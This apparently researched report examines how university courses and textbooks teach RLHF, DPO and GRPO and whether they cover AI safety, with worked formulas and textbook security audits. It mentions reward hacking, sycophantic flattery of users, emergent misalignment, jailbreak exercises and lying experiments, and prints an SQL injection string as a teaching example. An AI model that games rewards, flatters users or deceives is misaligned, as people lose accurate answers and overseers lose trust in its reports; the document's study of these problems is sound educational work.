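loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Yang's example compares two summaries of a news report about an earthquake in San Francisco. One mentions minor damage and no injuries, while the other says the Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes and wildfires. The loss shrinks as the first summary's score rises relative to the second's. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, adding 10 to both would not change it.

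**The penalized reward.** The language model then trains to earn a high reward, minus a charge for drifting away from its starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

On average, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Because the reward model was trained on only a limited set of comparisons, a language model trained without the penalty can drift towards strange text that scores well but no person would like.

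**Direct preference optimization.** For any reward r, there is an exact formula for the model that does best on the penalized objective:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since that would mean adding up every possible answer. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward in terms of the model itself:

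r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

The model doesn't have to write new answers during training, and a student needs only four probabilities for each pair.

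Suppose β is 0.1, the value the CS336 staff recommend. After some training, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, so the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the frozen copy does. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1, so the model gives it about 0.37 times the frozen copy's probability. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Training has lowered the loss on this pair from about 0.69, its value at the start, when both log-ratios were zero.

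**The group-relative reward.** GRPO, the method that CS336 and NYU students use for RLVR, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, with the rest of the group:

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

If one answer in four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. The right answer gets +1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Students also try a simpler version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Another rule, called clipping, removes the incentive for the model to change too much on a single batch of answers.

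The version of GRPO in both handouts has no KL penalty, so no term in the objective keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This does little harm in a mathematics exercise, but a student who later reuses the code on a safety-trained chatbot would be optimizing only for correct answers.

### One loss for helpfulness, refusal and style

The loss of 0.55 in the DPO example would be the same whether the preferred answer was more helpful than the rejected one, declined a dangerous request or used a warmer tone. Swapping the two answers in any of these pairs would train the model just as readily toward the opposite preference. In the worked example, the margin would become −0.3 and the loss about 0.85.

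The CS336 supplement uses Anthropic data that comes in four files, three with names beginning "helpful" and one "harmless". Anthropic's researchers deliberately let the raters decide what those words meant. Students read three examples of each kind and say whether they agree with the raters. They then merge the four files and train on everything at once, so the finished model reflects whatever balance of helpful and harmless examples the data has.

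The choice of test matters as much as the data. A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests and terribly on AlpacaEval. A student who ran only AlpacaEval might discard the safer of two models without knowing it.

### Other general courses

Most general courses present post-training chiefly as the step that makes a language model useful. In *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, a guest lecture at Georgia Tech, Park (2026) began with models from 2020 and 2022, asked students what had happened in between, and answered "Post-training!" The agenda ran from SFT through RLHF and DPO to RLVR. In *LLM Alignment*, taught at Virginia Tech, Vu (2025) listed safety as one of six qualities that post-training can improve, alongside instruction following, creativity, factuality, code and mathematics. A year later, in *Instruction tuning & alignment*, Vu (2026) used the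 same six and called SFT followed by RLHF the "AI alignment pipeline". Some courses therefore still use the word "alignment", but they do not necessarily give safety more room.

Other lecturers name safety as a purpose in its own right. Heintz told students in Linköping that preference training serves to improve "general answer quality and safety". In autumn 2025, the lecturer of a language processing course at UMass introduced instruction tuning by describing what can go wrong without it, including dangerous medical answers, abuse and stereotypes. Lecturers in safety courses sometimes have to point out the other benefits, as in one at UCSD, where students learned that post-training methods are "not just for safety" and also improve reasoning and instruction following.

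A few general courses go further and teach the checks alongside training. *RLHF, Alignment*, a 2026 lecture for an introductory AI course at the University of Washington, places the language model inside a larger system that filters inputs and outputs, keeps a log and passes difficult cases to a person. Students then consider where humans should get involved. The retailer's chatbot needed something close to this system, which requires no training run. Another Washington course, on deep learning, offered RLHF only as extra credit, for a model that writes image captions.

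CSE 5525, a language processing course at Ohio State University, demands the most of its students. Its autumn 2025 slides, *Alignment of LLMs (Part 1)*, cover a safety evaluation called DecodingTrust and carry the course numbers of a class at another university. Borrowed material can therefore include safety content as well as omit it. In spring 2026, *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026) had students take a one-billion-parameter model through SFT and DPO, then compare the two versions on instruction following, safety, mathematics and coding. Students had to analyse changes in refusals and resistance to adversarial prompts, and explain any new failures that the alignment step had introduced. Doing this work soundly earned about 70% of the project grade, and students chose extensions for the rest, such as plotting refusals against task performance. Each student received $250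 of computing credit, which removes the kind of expense that might deter someone from the CS336 supplement. Students could still skip this work by proposing a different project.

The table applies the four questions from the start of this reference to CS336 and four other courses whose materials are detailed enough. It includes a Columbia post-training assignment in which students train a small model to solve school math problems.

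| Material | Stated purpose | Score that decides success | Safety part | Search for other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, CS336 required part | Better mathematical reasoning | Correct answers on competition problems | None | Yes, but only errors in answers and grading |
| Stanford, CS336 supplement | An assistant that follows instructions and refuses malicious ones | Four benchmarks, one for safety | Substantial, but optional | Yes, including red-teaming |
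| Yang, CS224N lecture | Outputs that people prefer | Mostly human or model preferences and knowledge tests | Five minutes on limits, more on biased raters | The lecturer shows failures |
| *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* | Understand what alignment changes, helps and harms | Quality of the work and analysis, with four test sets | Required in this project | Yes, including adversarial prompts |
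| NYU, reasoning assignment | Better mathematical reasoning | Correct answers on mathematics and number puzzles | None | Yes, but only errors in answers and grading |
| Columbia, post-training assignment | Solve school mathematics problems | Correct answers on GSM8K | None among its five parts | None among its five parts |

The required work at Stanford, NYU and Columbia presents these methods as capability tools. The CS336 supplement and the Ohio State project both treat DPO as a tool for capability and safety, and the Ohio State project comes closest to teaching that engineers have to check DPO's effects on safety. Yang's lecture is harder to classify because it focuses mainly on usefulness but would also teach an attentive student that reward models are unreliable.

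Six assignments and slide decks are too few to establish what is typical, but the table shows that the methods a course teaches don't determine whether it includes safety. Ohio State and Columbia both had students post-train a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, but only Ohio State's project listed a safety test among its requirements.

### Is following instructions a form of control?

A lecturer who teaches RLHF as the step that makes a model useful can argue that this is already a safety lesson. People can't supervise a system that doesn't follow their instructions, and a raw language model often doesn't. Fine-tuning gives the user a way to steer the model, which can also learn to follow the instruction "don't help with this". On this view, a course that spends two weeks on SFT and RLHF is teaching control during that time, even if the lectures aren't labeled that way.

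Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, made a related case for the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. This approach will have problems when people can't tell whether an action is good, or when a model behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave. But researchers can hardly study those harder problems before the simple approach works, and more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge actions, build on it.

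Critics of this research pointed out that RLHF helped turn language models into products, and that the success of ChatGPT drew money into AI and may have left less time to solve the harder problems. Christiano thought this effect was small, partly because developers had other ways to fix the most obvious faults of early chatbots. The argument is about the pace of AI development, which lecturers can't do much about.

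*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the weaknesses of RLHF by whether they arise in the human raters, the reward model, or the training of the language model. Some of these weaknesses can be reduced, but others can't be overcome within RLHF. For instance, people can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, so a model trained on their approval may learn to produce answers that only look right. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers should use RLHF as one safeguard among several. Students who have only seen a benchmark score rise after RLHF have no reason to suspect these limitations.

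The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Christiano also warned against vaguely associating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment. The defence applies to research that uses RLHF to find out where human judgement fails. A student might conclude from a lecture on the "alignment pipeline" that a model must be under control because it was trained with RLHF, but the defence doesn't support that conclusion.

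Lecturers vary in how much they encourage that mistake, and it would be unfair to accuse some of them of hiding the limits. Yang told students that chatbots earn rewards for sounding authoritative whether or not they are right, that raters' biases can enter models, and that RLHF may never fix some of the models' faults. The complaint applies more strongly to required homework, where students form their working habits. The mathematics assignments can't be defended as alignment on the grounds that instruction following is a kind of control, because a model that solves more equations isn't necessarily easier to steer.

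The better argument for those assignments is that a general course has a few weeks for post-training, reasoning models now dominate the field, and students at some universities, including Stanford, can take a separate course on AI safety. Whether that is enough depends on how many students take one. For students who don't, the CS336 staff have already written a script for a safety test, and the easiest remedy is probably to run such a test before and after a training run that students are already doing.

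## Courses devoted to AI safety

Some universities offer whole courses on AI safety for students who want more than a general language model course requires. These courses usually have students look for harmful behaviour in models, or for flaws in the methods meant to prevent it.

### From reading groups to university courses

Much of the early teaching took place outside universities. AGI Safety Fundamentals, which began in 2021, held weekly discussions of set readings with a facilitator. It later became part of BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. BlueDot's alignment course introduces RLHF with the question "Why do AI systems today mostly do what we want?" The next two units cover how human feedback could work for more powerful models and how to stop anyone from gaming it. Many general courses end their coverage of alignment around the introduction of RLHF, before reaching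 these problems.

Student groups run similar programmes. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work outside the weekly meetings. In *Week 2*, participants learn that a better proxy for what people want helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, and that systems trained on human feedback can still find shortcuts. Someone who attends may understand the weaknesses of RLHF better than a student who has implemented it, but the format leaves little time to train or test a model.

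The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released Introduction to ML Safety in 2022 as a course for people who already knew some machine learning. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, organised the course around technical problems such as robustness and monitoring, and included programming exercises. He later wrote a textbook on the subject.

Regular university courses followed slowly. In early 2024, the instructor of one graduate course wrote in *About This Course* that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the fifth on alignment at a major university, and that three of the other four were less than six months old. The count depends on what qualifies as a regular course on alignment, but the subject was clearly new to universities. Elad Hazan's list of courses, *Teaching*, includes a Princeton seminar on AI safety and alignment from autumn 2023. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*,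 which appears from its dates to have run that same autumn, included a homework assignment on RLHF.

The 2024 instructor warned students that many of the founding ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. Lecturers now have more teaching material to draw on. For example, the Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, recommends lecture notes from the University of Toronto, Cornell and Harvard.

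### Replicating failures at Harvard

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works part-time at OpenAI, first taught Harvard's CS 2881R in autumn 2025. The course drew 274 expressions of interest and ended up with 65 students. Applicants had to complete a "homework zero" that reproduced a result on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Anyone who finished the homework had therefore fine-tuned a model and checked it for misbehaviour before the first lecture.

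Barak told students in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that the course would focus on measurement and scale. Developers can often improve what they can measure, but safety is harder to measure than accuracy because it may depend on a model's worst behaviour or on how several systems and people interact.

Every student completed two projects. For the first, groups reproduced one of five published safety results and added a small variation, such as a different model or dataset. For the second, they wrote a research paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. The staff reimbursed computing costs of up to about $50 per group for the first project and $500 for the second, and most groups spent much less.

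One student final project in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) investigated subliminal learning, a failure in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a hidden trait, such as a preference for owls, from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A developer reading the data would find nothing wrong. Other groups tried to identify an unknown model from its answers to a few questions, or studied how chatbots might contribute to delusions.

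Volunteers also presented a small experiment at most lectures. According to Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), the plan for the third week was to have a red team collect jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) while a blue team measured how the model responded with different amounts of reasoning. That week's lecture, by two Anthropic employees, also covered lessons from software security, including buffer overflows. An experiment planned for a later week would test whether impossible tasks or conflicting goals led a model to lie.

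Harvard's course introduced RLHF in the second week, in a lecture on how developers train modern models. The required reading included the InstructGPT paper and two DeepSeek papers on reasoning, and would have suited CS336 almost as well. The course differed from CS336 six weeks later, when a lecture on reward hacking and deception covered bad behaviour "tied to training objectives". Harvard therefore taught RLHF as a baseline with known failures.

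The 2026 course kept this pairing. Barak (2026) lectured on training in the third week, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a lecture called "Grading, Reward Hacking, and Alignment" in the sixth. Nicholas Carlini, who had spoken on attacks the year before, lectured in the second week on models' abilities in hacking and cyber defence.

The 2025 course included less practical work than this list of experiments might suggest. Only one group presented each week, and the presentations earned no credit. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written during the term, Barak said he feared that students learn less when the lectures get too philosophical and they don't have enough hands-on experience. Some students agreed. One who had enjoyed homework zero was surprised that the classes consisted of reading and discussion.

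### Attacking models at UC San Diego

Students had more regular practice in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025). Groups of four handed in eight weekly homeworks worth 40% of the grade. A project and a closed-book quiz were worth 25% each, and the rest came from attendance and a reading log.

During class, students programmed an attack on an image classifier. It used gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a model, to find small changes to a picture that make the classifier give the wrong label. Two days later they tried to jailbreak TritonGPT, the university's AI assistant. The following weeks covered poisoned training data, privacy, AI text detectors and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-made). The course spent three lectures on watermarking and one on existential risk, so "safety" in this course often meant something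 close to security.

The lecture on RLHF came two weeks before students tried to break a chatbot. Wang (2025), in *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment*, opened with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and asked students what could go wrong if someone ordered a robot to cure cancer. Wang then cited GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users, as an example of training that went too far towards pleasing people, and compared it with the way Instagram and TikTok recommend whatever people already like. The lecture then presented RLHF, its AI-feedback variant, DPO and SFT as the four popular ways to align a model. Students therefore learned about RLHF mainly as a solution, though one with a visible fault.

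Wang also taught best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training. The model writes N answers, a scoring model rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. How much this improves safety depends on how reliably the scorer rates safe answers above unsafe ones. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time and the samples are independent. If the scorer always rates safe answers higher, then with four samples the user sees an unsafe answer only when all four are unsafe, which happens once in 10,000 attempts (0.1⁴). If the scores are unrelated to safety, the rate stays at 10%.

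Some of this teaching has spread to CS 5434, a course called Trustworthy AI, which also treated RLHF as a baseline with known failures. Its lecture *Alignment* (2025) cites Wang's slides and repeats Wang's puzzle about a robot that can save only one of two drowning people. The lecture goes further than Wang's slides into where rewards come from, covering four sources: a list of good and bad words, a program that checks the output, paid human raters, and a model that imitates the raters. It notes that each has problems. A month later, *Reasoning & Reward Hacking* (2025) listed seven papers for the same class on how systems exploit or misread their goals.

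### RLHF as a voting problem

Penn began offering a more theoretical course in autumn 2026. Roth's home page, *Aaron Roth*, gives its title as "CIS 7000: The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment". A reader can answer only the first of the four questions, about purpose, from the title. Roth's recent papers include "Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment", so the course may treat RLHF as a problem in social choice, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision. This is a guess, because professors often teach things they don't research.

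Students in Northwestern's *COMP_SCI 496* read and present recent papers that apply social choice to RLHF, then extend the ideas in research projects. The course is open to computer science doctoral students and others with special permission. They study a weakness in RLHF that a larger dataset wouldn't necessarily fix.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 users mildly prefer answer A and 30 strongly prefer answer B. On a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 0.3 to each of the 70, B is worth 0.9 to each of the 30, and each answer is worth nothing to everyone else. The average value is 0.21 for A and 0.27 for B, so B serves the users better on average.

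In RLHF, though, people only say which answer they prefer. Suppose each person chooses A with this probability, where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss:

P(A) = σ(10 × (value of A − value of B))

The 70 choose A about 95% of the time and the 30 almost never do, so A wins about 67% of all comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled choices will score A higher, and RLHF will push the language model towards A, even though A has the lower average value. The 30 feel three times as strongly as the 70, but each of their choices counts only once.

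*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how severe this problem can be. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could achieve to the average value achieved by the method's model. In the example, a model that always gave answer A would have a ratio of 0.27 to 0.21, or about 1.3. Let β be the multiplier that was 10 above (not the β in the DPO formula). When β is large, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about β, even without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers people would prefer to any rival's at least half the time, has a distortion of about β/2, and no method can guarantee lower distortion. Real users may be far from the worst case, so these figures don't measure how much RLHF disappoints people in practice.

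An engineer adapting a shop's chatbot is unlikely to calculate a distortion, but one who has taken the course might at least ask whose preferences the training pairs represent, a question that nothing in the usual DPO script would prompt.

### The four questions applied to safety courses

| Course | Stated purpose | What decides success | Safety part | Search for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2025 | Measure and improve alignment and safety | A replicated result, then a research paper and poster | Required | Yes, mostly by testing published claims |
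| UC San Diego, 2025 | Align models, and also make them more capable | Homework, a project and a quiz | Required | Yes, including attacks on working systems |
| Northwestern | Improve RLHF with ideas from social choice | Presentations and a research project | Required | Yes, but mostly in theory |

None of the three safety courses uses a model's benchmark score as the main measure of success, unlike the required homework at Stanford, NYU and Columbia. Students in the safety courses therefore have a reason to keep examining a model after its score goes up. Everyone who takes one of these courses has to study safety, but the courses are usually optional for the degree.

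Safety courses also share some purposes with general courses. UMass' *CS 690S* (2026), a course on alignment, gives "both safety and practicality" as reasons to align AI systems. One Harvard student wrote that their course had shown how closely alignment is tied to capabilities, and that even people who study capabilities should therefore follow safety research, since it can make models better as well as safer. The student may well have learned to run safety tests, but the lesson they reported was partly about improving capabilities.

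### What students reported

Students liked the Harvard course. In Harvard (2025), the official evaluation, 44 of the 65 students responded, though not to every question. Of the 35 who rated the course overall, 23 called it excellent, and the average was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. They were less happy with the feedback on their work, rating it 3.59 on average, slightly below the department's 3.68. Several asked for problem sets or more technical lectures.

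Of the 32 students who answered the evaluation's question about future plans, 18 said that the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so", and only one said "not at all". Those 18 are 56% of the students who answered but only 28% of the class, which would be the true share if the course had no such effect on the 33 who didn't answer. The true share is probably between the two, since students whose plans a course has changed have more reason to fill in the form.

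The head teaching assistant collected a second set of 21 anonymous responses and used ChatGPT to summarise them. Many students said the course had refined their understanding of AI safety, and some planned research or further study in it. Others said it had confirmed an existing interest. Tan and colleagues also surveyed students on their own course in Japan, and their survey has the same basic limits.

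Students fill in these forms at the end of term, before most of them have trained a model for an employer, so even an accurate report of what they learned doesn't show which safety techniques they later use by default. None of Harvard's questions covered what students did when nobody required a safety test. Satisfaction is even weaker evidence, because it can reflect famous guest speakers, a light workload or the snacks, which one Harvard student praised.

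### Teachers who work for AI companies

The sharpest criticism in the Harvard evaluation was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student who wrote this wanted more chances to challenge the guest speakers, and thought that putting almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. Other students valued the view from inside the industry. Of the 29 students who responded, 27 agreed that they felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics.

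Barak had anticipated part of the criticism. The syllabus disclosed the potential conflict of interest and invited students to raise concerns with the staff or the university. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak described trying to find speakers with a range of views, but conceded that it was easier to recruit from OpenAI and to teach the methods used there. Barak then named seven confirmed speakers from other organizations. The list addresses the concern about a single company better than the concern about the industry, because four of the seven worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The other three came from METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which test or study AI systems but don't sell leading models.

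In an online discussion of the course, one commenter raised a more basic objection. OpenAI wants to develop AI that can improve itself, which the commenter considered extremely dangerous, and courses with close ties to the company might neglect this danger and focus on harms that could embarrass the company sooner. Another commenter replied that the ties were acceptable as long as the instructor made clear that many reasonable people find the companies' conduct irresponsible. This commenter was more concerned that the people most worried about AI rarely get to teach such courses. Harvard held a lecture on self-improving AI in both years, and the 2026 speakers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent critic of the race to build such systems. However, the lecture titles alone aren't enough to tell how strongly anyone argued the companies' case.

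Companies can also influence a course through its tools. The AI company Thinking Machines gave UC San Diego's students access to Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, for homework, demonstrations and projects. UC San Diego says sponsors don't influence grading or content, but students may keep using Tinker at work. Without such access, a university with little computing power might have offered less practical work.

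### Do separate courses change defaults?

The influence of these courses is hard to judge because students choose to take them, and some of Harvard's students were clearly interested in safety beforehand. Chooi, Siwek and Wang introduced themselves in a post for the 2025 course. Chooi was already helping to run the university's AI safety student group, and Siwek had read a book on the alignment problem over the summer. In 2026, one of the second-year students who wrote up Schulman's lecture was already researching jailbreaks.

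Not everyone fits that description. When asked why they enrolled in 2025, students ticked "elective" 22 times and "concentration or department requirement" 14 times. The second option probably means that the course counted towards a requirement, not that everyone on a degree had to take it. One student was already interested in bias and privacy but found the technical side of safety new. Another, who wasn't very worried about AI, praised the course but did not change research direction.

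Harvard's staff chose students by homework score, interest and background, which strengthened the selection effect. The roughly 200 interested people who did not get a place would make a better comparison group than students who never applied. Comparing them with the admitted students would still be less convincing than a lottery, because the staff picked the more interested applicants. A fair test would admit qualified applicants by lottery, give those admitted and those turned away the same fine-tuning job a year later without mentioning safety, and record who ran a safety evaluation.

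This kind of course also seems unlikely to work if everyone had to take it. The head teaching assistant thought the course would have gone less well with undergraduates, because much of its structure depended on students who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades. A compulsory version would need clearer marking and more fixed assignments, and might look more like UC San Diego's.

Supporters can answer that the main aim was to train safety specialists, not to change every engineer's habits. Barak wrote that the course would be a great success if its graduates went to work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. A specialist who writes a good safety test, or adds one to a popular library, could affect thousands of engineers who never took a safety course. The Harvard projects suit this aim. The head teaching assistant argued that universities should check how well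 published safety results hold up, and 23 of 29 students rated the course excellent for assignments that could lead to talks or publications. This is a reasonable defence of specialist courses, but it depends on other people adopting the graduates' tools, which the course evaluations can't measure.

More students may soon be taking such courses. In October 2026, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that student interest in AI safety was surging and that colleges were rushing to prepare students for new careers (Geller, 2026, *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*). If universities add enough places, the classes should include more people with only a mild interest in safety, whose habits a course can change more. Otherwise, instructors will have to reject more applicants, and those who select students as Harvard did will fill their classes with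 the students who least needed persuading that safety matters.

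## What textbooks say about security and alignment

Engineers keep textbooks after a course ends and copy code from them, so they may still use an example printed without a warning after they have forgotten what the lecturer said about it. Security researchers have checked the examples in two kinds of computing textbook. Nobody appears to have done the same for alignment, but several of the relevant books are free online, so anyone can read how they present RLHF and DPO.

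### SQL injection in database textbooks

Taylor and Sakharkar (2019), in *');DROP TABLE textbooks;--*, examined how database textbooks treat SQL injection, an attack on programs that build database commands out of text typed by a user. SQL is the usual language for such commands. Suppose the retailer's website lets customers look up their orders by name, and the program joins whatever they type to the rest of a command:

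`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + typed + "'"`

A customer who types Ana gets Ana's orders. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, and the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the attacker sees everyone's orders. A slightly longer input may also let the attacker add a new command, such as one that deletes the table.

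The standard defence is a parameterized query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, `WHERE customer = @name`, and the database prepares the command before the name arrives. The database then treats whatever the user types only as a name. The safe version is hardly longer than the unsafe one, so a textbook author gives up very little by using it.

Taylor and Sakharkar looked up the latest undergraduate database course at each of the top 50 US computer science departments and found seven textbooks in use. They counted 745 SQL examples in the most recent editions, excluding end-of-chapter exercises. Only 59 took user input. Of those, 55 used parameters and four (6.8%) were vulnerable to SQL injection.

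Most of the examples that could have been unsafe were therefore safe, but the books explained why much less often. Five of the seven showed parameterized queries and five had a chapter on security, but only two mentioned SQL injection. Three books taught the safe method without giving the main reason for it. A student who learned from one of them might write safe code for years, then find the unsafe version in an online tutorial and see nothing wrong with it.

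The four unsafe examples came from two books. One was *Fundamentals of Database Systems*, which also explains the attack well. In one listing, an unsafe command appears a few lines above the safe version, and the warning comes two pages later. Someone skimming for code to adapt would reach the unsafe command first. This edition, from 2015, was the newest of the seven books, so age alone can't explain the unsafe examples.

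Taylor and Sakharkar set out to argue for more coverage of security in their position paper, but their counts are simple enough for anyone to repeat. They found that three of the textbooks accounted for 81% of the courses, so correcting a few pages could reach many students. They suggested that textbook authors recruit a "security editor" to check the code.

### Unsafe functions in systems textbooks

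Almansoori, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Textbook Underflow*, moved on to computer systems, the course in which students learn how a running program uses memory. They began with 30 leading US research universities and dropped five that had no such course or didn't teach it in C or C++. The other 25 used 13 textbooks between them. From their earlier study of instructors' and students' code, they took a list of the functions that most easily cause harm:

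- strcpy and strcat, which copy text or join it to other text
- gets, which reads a line of input
- sprintf and vsprintf, which write formatted text
- system, which runs a command as if someone had typed it into the computer's command line

All of these except `system` can write past the end of the memory set aside for the result. The danger of `system` is closer to SQL injection, because a user who supplies part of the command may be able to add another command. The researchers searched digital copies of the books for the function names and for words such as "overflow", "attack" and "exploit", then read the surrounding text. Two books were available only as poor scans, so the researchers searched those by hand.

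Nearly every book included strcpy, but only four labelled it unsafe. Seven warned about at least one function on the list, most often gets, which cannot be used safely. Two books used gets without mentioning its security flaw. One was *The C Programming Language*, which nine of the 25 universities were still using. Its second edition appeared in 1988, the year of the Morris worm, and could hardly have taken the worm into account.

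Some authors use functions that they had warned about. *Computer Systems: A Programmer's Perspective*, the most popular of the 13 books, explains in detail how a buffer overflow works and how to guard against one. It later uses `strcpy` in a program that reads commands from the user. The code is safe as printed because the buffer that holds the command is the same size as the buffer that receives the copy. If a student enlarges only the first, a long command will overflow the second. *Advanced Programming in the UNIX Environment* warns about the `system` function but passes a user's text straight to it in a lesson about measuring how long programs take.

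Two books described overflows as "undefined behavior", the C language's term for code whose result the language doesn't specify. The term is accurate, but a student could easily take it to mean only that the program might crash, and not realize that an attacker who understands the program can sometimes choose what it does.

### The case for simple examples

Textbook authors have a reasonable defence for leaving security checks out of their examples. A beginner learning how C handles memory already has a lot to hold in mind, and every extra check distracts from the lesson. Almansoori and colleagues accept that unsafe functions can keep an example simple, and that more security material could overwhelm students in an already full course or repeat what a later elective will cover.

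They reply that students in a systems course already have to learn how memory is laid out, which is most of what they need to understand an overflow. A simple example can also be safe. For instance, strcpy is safe when it copies fixed text that the programmer chose and that fits the space, and the lesson on timing could have run a fixed command. None of the 13 books stated this rule about fixed text.

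The reply is convincing about warnings and fixed text, but less convincing about replacement functions. To repair one example, Almansoori and colleagues use strncpy to copy at most 20 characters into a space for 20. C marks the end of a piece of text with an extra zero, and if the input has 20 characters or more, strncpy fills the space and leaves the zero out. The next function to read the text may then continue into neighbouring memory. A proper repair needs another line of code and another explanation, which textbook authors want to spare beginners, whereas a one-sentence warning adds much less for them to learn.

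A textbook chapter on fine-tuning could likewise include one sentence explaining that training on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. Adding a safety test after every example would clutter the chapter.

### How machine learning textbooks introduce the subject

*Analysis of Motivations in Machine Learning Textbooks* (Malik, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an audit of machine learning textbooks, but it examines how textbook authors persuade readers that the subject is worth learning, not what they teach about security and alignment. The team used a Google search to find ten introductory books that are free online, published between 1997 and 2025, and analysed only the introductions. Two researchers marked passages with 14 labels, such as learning goals, humour and applications. They agreed on the definitions using two of the books before labelling the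 other eight, then divided each label's count by the length of the introduction.

The table gives four of the codes. The averages treat every book equally, however long its introduction is.

| Code | Books that use it | Average per 1,000 words | Highest rate in one book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current successes | 10 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Applications | 8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Field-wide problems | 9 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
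| Limitations of particular methods | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On average, successes appeared about 17 times as often as limitations. The successes included IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and programs that filter spam. The three books that mentioned limitations all date from 2016 or later. Describing a limitation can also promote the subject. For example, one book described how Cyc, a huge store of facts entered by hand, struggled with the complexity of the real world, which gives readers a reason to learn the newer methods that follow.

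Nine of the ten books had some text coded as "field-wide problems", which sounds closer to safety and covered matters such as bias and whether other researchers can reproduce a result. The book with by far the highest rate used part of its introduction to explain how hard it is to turn people's informal knowledge into something a computer can process, which is an important problem but has little to do with harmful behaviour.

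Malik and colleagues had no code for safety, misuse or harm, so their figures can't show how often textbook authors mention them. An introduction is also meant to interest the reader, and a book that opens with Deep Blue may have a whole chapter on failures later. The rates don't measure how much space each mention takes up, since a phrase and a long passage each count once. The study is best read as a description of the first impression free textbooks give. A student who reads one on their own will probably read about several things machine learning can do before reading about anything it does badly.

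### One alignment chapter in detail

Alignment is harder to leave out of a book on language models. Xiao and Zhu devote the fourth of their six chapters to it, 49 pages between prompting and the techniques for running a finished model. They write that a model that has learned to predict text may still fail to follow instructions and may produce harmful or biased content. Judging by these aims, they present alignment methods as tools for both capability and oversight.

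Their examples are mostly about capability. The sample data for supervised fine-tuning includes summarising an article, translating a sentence and sorting spam. They present safety as a reason for RLHF. They write that if someone asks how to hack into a computer system, a well-aligned model should advise against it and explain the consequences, and that it is difficult to write down all such judgements a model will need.

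However, the chapter's example of collecting preferences is a customer asking about a late order. One reply apologises and the other tells the customer not to stress. The model that judges the replies has instructions to favour courtesy, clarity and a positive tone. Those instructions suit customer service, but if the retailer's graduate copied them, the chatbot would learn to be polite without learning anything specific about dangerous requests.

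Xiao and Zhu do more to teach readers to distrust scores. They cover over-optimization against an imperfect reward, comparing the model to a student who copies homework to collect the points. They say that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution, and suggest combining several reward models. They also show two solutions to a math problem that both reach the correct answer, 35, although one contains mistakes along the way. This matters for RLVR because a reward that depends only on the final answer would give both solutions equal credit.

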